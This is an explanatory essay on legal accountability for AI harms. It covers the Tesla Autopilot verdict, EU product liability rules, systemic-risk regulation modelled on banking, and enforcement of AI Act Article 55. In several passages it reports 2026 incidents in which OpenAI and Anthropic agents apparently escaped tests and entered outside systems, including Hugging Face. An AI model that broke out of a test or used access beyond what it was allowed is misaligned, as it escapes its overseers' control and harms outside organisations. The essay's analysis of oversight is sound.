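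In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause. He had admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention, and he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. His admission shows only that he was one cause. Tesla's better argument is that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts proposed limiting where drivers could use Autopilot, monitoring drivers with a camera, and braking automatically for objects outside the lane. Tesla said the experts only speculated that these changes would have made a difference.

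The three proposals should be judged separately. Tesla's tests of other cars are good evidence that automatic braking would not have stopped McGee's car. They are weaker evidence about the camera, which might have made him look up earlier. Limiting where Autopilot works might have made him more careful from the start, or he might have reached for his phone anyway. Under Florida law, juries must also consider the state of technical knowledge when the car was made, and a company may know how to build a safer design before anyone sells it.

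The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, argues that such verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features. It also warns that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for phantom threats and be hit from behind. These concerns are serious if a company has to pay merely because it offered a feature that some drivers abuse, but less convincing if it could cheaply have made that abuse harder.

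Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. If the court upholds liability, they want it to reduce punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot misled McGee about the car's safety (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November 2026, the appeal was still open and Tesla was asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

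### Two European directives

The EU is making it easier to claim against the makers of AI products, but it has abandoned a plan to do the same for negligence claims involving AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, damage to property or loss of personal data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so the sepsis vendor could not defend its tool just by proving that the tool met the vendor's own specification.

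If the tool was defective and contributed to a patient's death, the vendor would owe her family full compensation even if the hospital's cut in rounds also contributed. The vendor could then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. If several companies are liable under the directive, for example the vendor and the developer of a faulty model inside its tool, their liability is joint and several. A manufacturer can't use a contract to avoid paying the injured person. If the liable companies are insolvent, member states can choose to compensate victims through a special fund.

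The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Hilbert proposes a similar rule for American courts, under which a company would have to show that it took adequate care if its system caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

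Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private vendor, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

The directive does not cover the hospital's decision about nursing rounds, because that decision is not a product. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement. A claim against the hospital therefore still depends on national negligence law. Patients may prefer to sue the vendor because that case is easier to prove, even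 if the hospital contributed more to the harm.

### Harms that lawsuits can't reach

All of these rules depend on somebody suing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with AI, partly because harms are hard to trace and many firms share responsibility. Better access to evidence would help, but lawsuits still could not address some harms.

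If an error costs ten million people $3 each, the total is $30 million, but none of them has a reason to hire a lawyer. A class action can combine their claims if they all lost money in similar ways. A class action is much less useful when false AI-generated statements gradually make people distrust the news, because nobody can say how much any one reader lost.

In other cases people have lost something substantial but don't know it. Hilbert cites research finding that discriminatory pricing cost Black and Latino borrowers in the United States $765 million a year in extra interest. A borrower who sees only her own loan can't tell that a similar borrower paid less. Likewise, a hospital patient who recovers slowly may never learn that the tool failed to flag her.

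There may also be no identifiable defendant. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports that Jordi Weinstock, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, worries that an AI agent may pass work to thousands of others until nobody can reconstruct who decided what. He proposes that agents carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owners and permissions. The tags would help with companies that want to comply, but someone who intends harm could remove them. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, he suggests insurance pools or government compensation funds.

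American vaccine makers pay into a fund of this kind through a tax on every dose. Hilbert reports that about 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. People who may have been harmed can therefore receive compensation without proving causation. However, a flat tax costs a careful manufacturer as much as a careless one, so Hilbert would keep fault-based lawsuits alongside such funds.

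Finally, a loss may be larger than anyone can pay. Suppose an AI company worth $1 billion releases a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $1 million. It would expect to save money by not buying a $2 million safeguard that removed the danger. Joint and several liability would make little difference, since even the largest technology companies would struggle to pay $1 trillion. Compulsory insurance could make the company consider more of the damage, as long as insurers charged more for dangerous models. But the pool that covers American nuclear power stations, one of Hilbert's examples, holds only around $16 billion.

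## Legal duties to manage risks that no single actor controls

A health inspector can close a restaurant kitchen because it has rats, without waiting for a diner to fall ill or proving that the rats caused the illness. The owner is accountable for how he manages the risk, even if he hasn't caused the harm that a lawsuit for damages would require.

Regulators can enforce duties to manage risk before harm occurs, whereas a lawsuit for compensation would come too late to prevent it. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June 2026 that a test could continue, the company's AI agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face, so a court would have had no loss to compensate. A regulator could still have asked who had the authority to stop the test and what would have made them stop it.

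Duties are also easier to divide than a harm. Splitting the hospital's 70 unforecast misses between the vendor and the managers requires a convention such as Shapley's, but a law can require the vendor to test its tool on hard cases and the managers to count missed patients, and an inspector can check both. The weakness is that every firm may fulfil its own duty while their combined activity stays dangerous, so someone also has to monitor the whole system. Bank regulators reached this conclusion after the 2008 financial crisis.

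### What banks must do

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank could survive its own losses. They now also require the largest banks to hold extra capital based on the danger they pose to everyone else. The Basel Committee, where regulators from many countries agree on common standards, scores these banks on five equally weighted features: size, connections to other financial firms, how hard their services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. A bank's score on each feature is roughly its share of the total for all large banks.

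Suppose a bank's shares are 4%, 5%, 3%, 2% and 6%. The average is 4%, which puts the bank in a band where it must hold extra capital equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more). If those assets total $1 trillion, the bank needs another $20 billion of shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do.

The score measures how much damage the bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. The charge applies without proof that the bank has harmed anyone. Because the charge rises with the score, a bank has a reason to stay smaller and simpler.

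Governments also created bodies to watch the financial system as a whole, such as the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States and the European Systemic Risk Board. The European board can issue warnings and recommendations but can't give orders. Whoever receives a recommendation must follow it or explain why not.

| In banking | In AI |
|---|---|
| **An agreed score for the danger a firm poses to others** | None. The AI Act relies on models' capabilities and training computation |
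| **A charge that rises with the danger** | Extra duties that apply in full or not at all |
| **Capital that absorbs losses** | Insurance, for some kinds of harm |
| **Reports of who owes money to whom** | Little public information on who depends on which model |
| **Stress tests of many banks against the same shock** | Tests that mostly examine one model at a time |
| **A body that watches the whole** | Several bodies that each watch a part |

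The last three rows could carry over to AI fairly easily. A regulator could ask hospitals which models they depend on, then work out what would happen if the most popular one failed for a day.

The first three are harder. Regulators can add up banks' assets and debts because they are all in money, but there is no common unit for a cyberattack and a loss of trust in the news. Capital can cover a bad loan but can't reverse a pandemic. According to *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), financial systemic risk comes from failures inside a network of institutions, and crises such as 2008 have left good records of it, whereas the risks of general-purpose AI also arise from how models affect the society around them and are still largely speculative.

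Even in banking, the score for systemic importance is a convention, and a bank that scores low can still pose a systemic risk. Silicon Valley Bank was too small to be on the international list of systemically important banks, but when it collapsed in March 2023, American regulators used emergency powers reserved for systemic risks to protect all its depositors.

### Duties under the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, as the Act defines it. They must evaluate their models (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) notes that the duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from a model's development,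 release and use.

The Act leaves the details to the voluntary Code of Practice of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

A developer that follows the Code first writes a framework explaining how it will judge risks and who in the company is responsible for them. It then identifies the risks of each model. For each model, it must consider the four risks that the Code names, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and look for others. It also writes scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm. One scenario at OpenAI might have been that a model in a hacking test gets onto the internet.

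To assess the risks, the developer tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits it has set in advance. One such limit might be the ability to break into well-protected systems without human help. The Code normally requires outside evaluators to test the model too, but it allows exceptions, for instance if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

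A developer that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it before going ahead. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, monitor how people use the model, or give access only to vetted customers at first. If such measures are not enough, it should hold the model back. When it releases the model, it gives the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

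A developer must report an incident within a set time of learning that its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious breach of cybersecurity, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment. Anthropic took up to three months to notice that its models had entered real companies' systems during Irregular's tests, and a five-day deadline would have had no effect until it noticed. Reporting deadlines therefore work only if developers also monitor their own tests.

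A developer that breaks these rules may be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict access to them. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the company thought it had a one-in-five chance of getting caught, its expected fine would be at most €120 million, and it might prefer that to a delay costing €200 million. The threat of losing the European market makes this gamble less attractive, and a higher chance of detection would too.

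### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, calls the earlier approach to supervision very cooperative.

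The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents. In September its spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, and it sent both companies further questions on 6 November.

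Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained why in an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wants to know how the companies have changed their safety practices since, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

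In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. At that point the Commission had not announced any breach of Article 55 or any fine.

The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt that the Act applies, while a Commission official argued that it can if a model escapes from a test and this affects the EU market. But on the official's reading, the Act would apply only after the escape, too late to prevent it. People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the companies may instead have failed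 to assess risks properly during internal research. This argument fits the purpose of risk management better, and Article 55 mentions risks from development, but a court would have to reconcile the argument with the exemption.

### What developers can't see

The developer of a language model may not know that a hospital uses it, let alone that the hospital has cut its nursing rounds. Critics therefore doubt that developers can assess risks that depend on how other people use their models. Carey adds that the Act leaves a gap, because developers of models with systemic risk have extensive duties, while a company that builds a product on such a model has to meet only some transparency rules, unless the Act classes the product as high-risk.

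Developers can still learn something about how their models are used. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor the requests it receives, and it can require customers by contract to report problems. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a channel for reports from companies that build on others' models. When a danger depends mostly on what a model can do, such as helping an amateur to make a virus, the developer is in the best position to test for it. The criticism does hold for dangers like the hospital's, which depend on how each ward works.

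### Letting firms define their own risks

Carey also argues that the Act's definition of systemic risk is so vague that developers largely decide what it means in practice. Developers know the most about the technology and took part in drafting the Code, and Carey expects them to favour risks they can measure. Carey assessed drafts of the Code, but the final version also ranks threats to fundamental rights below the named risks.

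Palumbo finds a similar freedom in the duty to mitigate. The Act does not indicate that a developer must address every risk it identifies, so the developer can choose which ones to reduce and how, under the Commission's supervision. Some discretion is sensible, since removing a trivial risk may not be worthwhile. But a developer that leaves a serious risk unaddressed should have to give its reasons to someone who can reject them.

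More precise rules would have their own problems. Carey cites the EU's rules on fishing nets, which were meant to protect stocks by letting small fish escape. Experts later questioned these rules because catching the largest fish removes those most likely to have large offspring. A law that prescribed exact tests for AI models could become outdated much faster.

Bank regulators let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their assets were, and found that different banks gave very different answers for the same assets. In 2017 the regulators agreed on a compromise that kept the banks' models but set a floor on their results. If the standard method gives $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a bank's own models can't reduce the figure below $72.5 billion.

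The Code requires every developer to consider the four named risks but lets each set its own limits. Regulators could set a minimum standard for these limits by choosing a few capabilities, such as carrying out a major cyberattack without human help, that every developer must treat as dangerous. They would probably find this harder than bank regulators did, because there is no agreed way yet to test for such capabilities.

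### Paperwork and audits

A developer could also complete all these steps on paper without making its models any safer. Kroll and colleagues found that in other industries, paperwork helps only if people use it to make decisions. Uuk reports that several organisations, along with researchers and members of the European Parliament, complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about test results and computation.

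A written commitment gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. California alleges a two-hour delay at OpenAI, which has a 30-minute rule for severe alerts, so the company has to explain why the rule did not apply or why staff did not follow it. Without the rule, OpenAI could call the delay a reasonable time to investigate.

Regulators can't check every commitment themselves, so some laws also rely on auditors. Illinois's 2026 law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) includes audit duties, and the DSA requires very large platforms to undergo outside audits of how they manage systemic risks. Unlike the outside evaluators in the Code, who test the model, an auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether managers acted on the results. At OpenAI, an evaluator might have found that the agents were good at hacking, but an auditor would have been more likely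 to notice that nobody had clear authority to stop a test.

The value of an audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework will easily pass a company whose framework is lax. Auditors may also be lenient with the companies that pay them. Before 2008, issuers of mortgage securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave their best ratings to many securities that later failed. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and charging the company for the audit.

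### Assessing particular uses

Some researchers would instead give the main task to deployers. Each deployer would assess and mitigate the risks of its own uses of AI, not systemic risks. It would start from a harm and map the people, organisations and devices that contribute to it before deciding where to intervene. These researchers argue that reducing the dangers of one component at a time may not reduce the harm.

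The main example is sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown. Developers can train models not to produce such images, but the companies that compile training data can remove them before training. Payment firms can refuse to serve websites that sell them, and search engines can stop listing those websites. American law now requires platforms to take such images down when a victim asks. Charities that work with victims can help identify the images, and victims may trust a charity more than they trust a technology company.

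This approach would have suited the hospital, because its managers would have had to ask how a patient with sepsis might go unnoticed, and they could hardly have answered without looking at the nursing rounds. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties don't apply to the hospital, because it hasn't developed a general-purpose model.

But deployers can't see every danger either. Twenty hospitals could each carefully assess their own use of the same model and still all fail at once when it fails. The approach also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing its own models and had not yet deployed them. And someone who downloads a model to make a weapon won't carry out an assessment at all.

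The two kinds of duty can coexist, and the AI Act already contains some of each. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use the system. This would likely apply to a city planning to use AI to help decide who receives welfare benefits. Uuk reports that deployers will have to use a template for these assessments, on which the Commission is consulting, and send the results to the authorities. If the authorities compared the results, they might notice that many cities were having trouble with the same model.

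### Who answers for the whole

Nobody in the EU is currently responsible for combining all these assessments. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, products that the models' own developers build on them, and AI within very large platforms, while national authorities supervise other AI systems. If the sepsis vendor had built its tool on another company's general-purpose model, the AI Office could question the model's developer, a medical-device regulator could examine the tool, and a health inspectorate could investigate the hospital. Each might find that the organization it oversees had met its duties, and none would have to ask how many patients went unnoticed because of the combination of model, tool and hospital.

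The Act created bodies that could exchange such information. National governments meet in the AI Board, and a Scientific Panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to dangerous general-purpose models. These two bodies are the closest counterparts to the European Systemic Risk Board, but neither has the job of tracking how hospitals, banks and power stations depend on the same models.

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to support it. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across countries and publishes the list of systemically important banks. Such a board would probably have no power to give orders, but if governments and companies had to follow its recommendations or explain why not, they could no longer say that nobody had asked them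 about the danger.

### Holding regulators to account

Regulators are also part of the safety control structure, and like any controller, they need a goal, power, feedback, and an accurate model of what they control. The Commission has a goal and, since August 2026, considerable power. But its feedback is poor, as it learned of some incidents from newspapers.

The AI Office also has few staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in its evaluation unit, while McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38 people. The European Central Bank, by comparison, has well over a thousand people to supervise just over a hundred large banks. Far fewer companies develop the most advanced AI models, but the methods for examining those models are much newer.

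A regulator should answer for what it did with the information and powers it had, including whether it checked companies' claims and how quickly it acted on warnings. It would be unfair to hold it accountable for every accident in its field. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank. The review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, and that supervisors had been too slow to make it fix its problems. The Commission could give a similar account of the summer's incidents, starting with when it received each report and what it did next.

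Several forums can demand such an account. The European Parliament can question Virkkunen, and it can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, though it is very unlikely to do so over one office's mistakes. As early as March 2025, some of its members joined other negotiators of the Act in urging her to reject the Code if it proved too weak (Benifei and Artigas, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). The European Court of Auditors can examine how well the AI Office spends its money. Anyone living in the EU can complain to the European Ombudsman about poor administration, but the Ombudsman can't force the Commission to change.

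Companies can challenge the Commission in court more easily than the public can. A company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel a fine. A citizen who thinks the Commission should have acted against a company can rarely bring a case, because she has to show that the matter concerns her directly and individually, which is hard when a risk threatens millions of people equally. The Commission therefore has more reason to fear a lawsuit when it acts against a company than when it fails to act.

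Civil society groups can apply some opposing pressure. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum in which they and companies advise the Commission. In April 2026 Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* criticised the Commission for taking so long to set up the forum and disclosing so little about the process. The forum held its second meeting in November, and one of its two new chairs comes from an organisation that had signed the letter. But its members can only advise the Commission and can't penalise it, so it isn't a forum in Bovens's sense.

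Regulators can also have conflicting aims. The European Commission wants Europe to catch up with the United States and China in AI, and the AI Office works on innovation as well as enforcement. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting the nuclear power industry while regulating it. Critics said this weakened its attention to safety, and Congress split the agency in two in 1974. The EU could do the same with the AI Office, or at least require it to publish its reasons whenever it decides not to act on a serious incident.

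Sometimes the institutions above a regulator are responsible for its failures. For example, if the AI Office overlooks a warning because it has too few people to read the reports, the European Parliament and the national governments should answer for that, because they set its budget.
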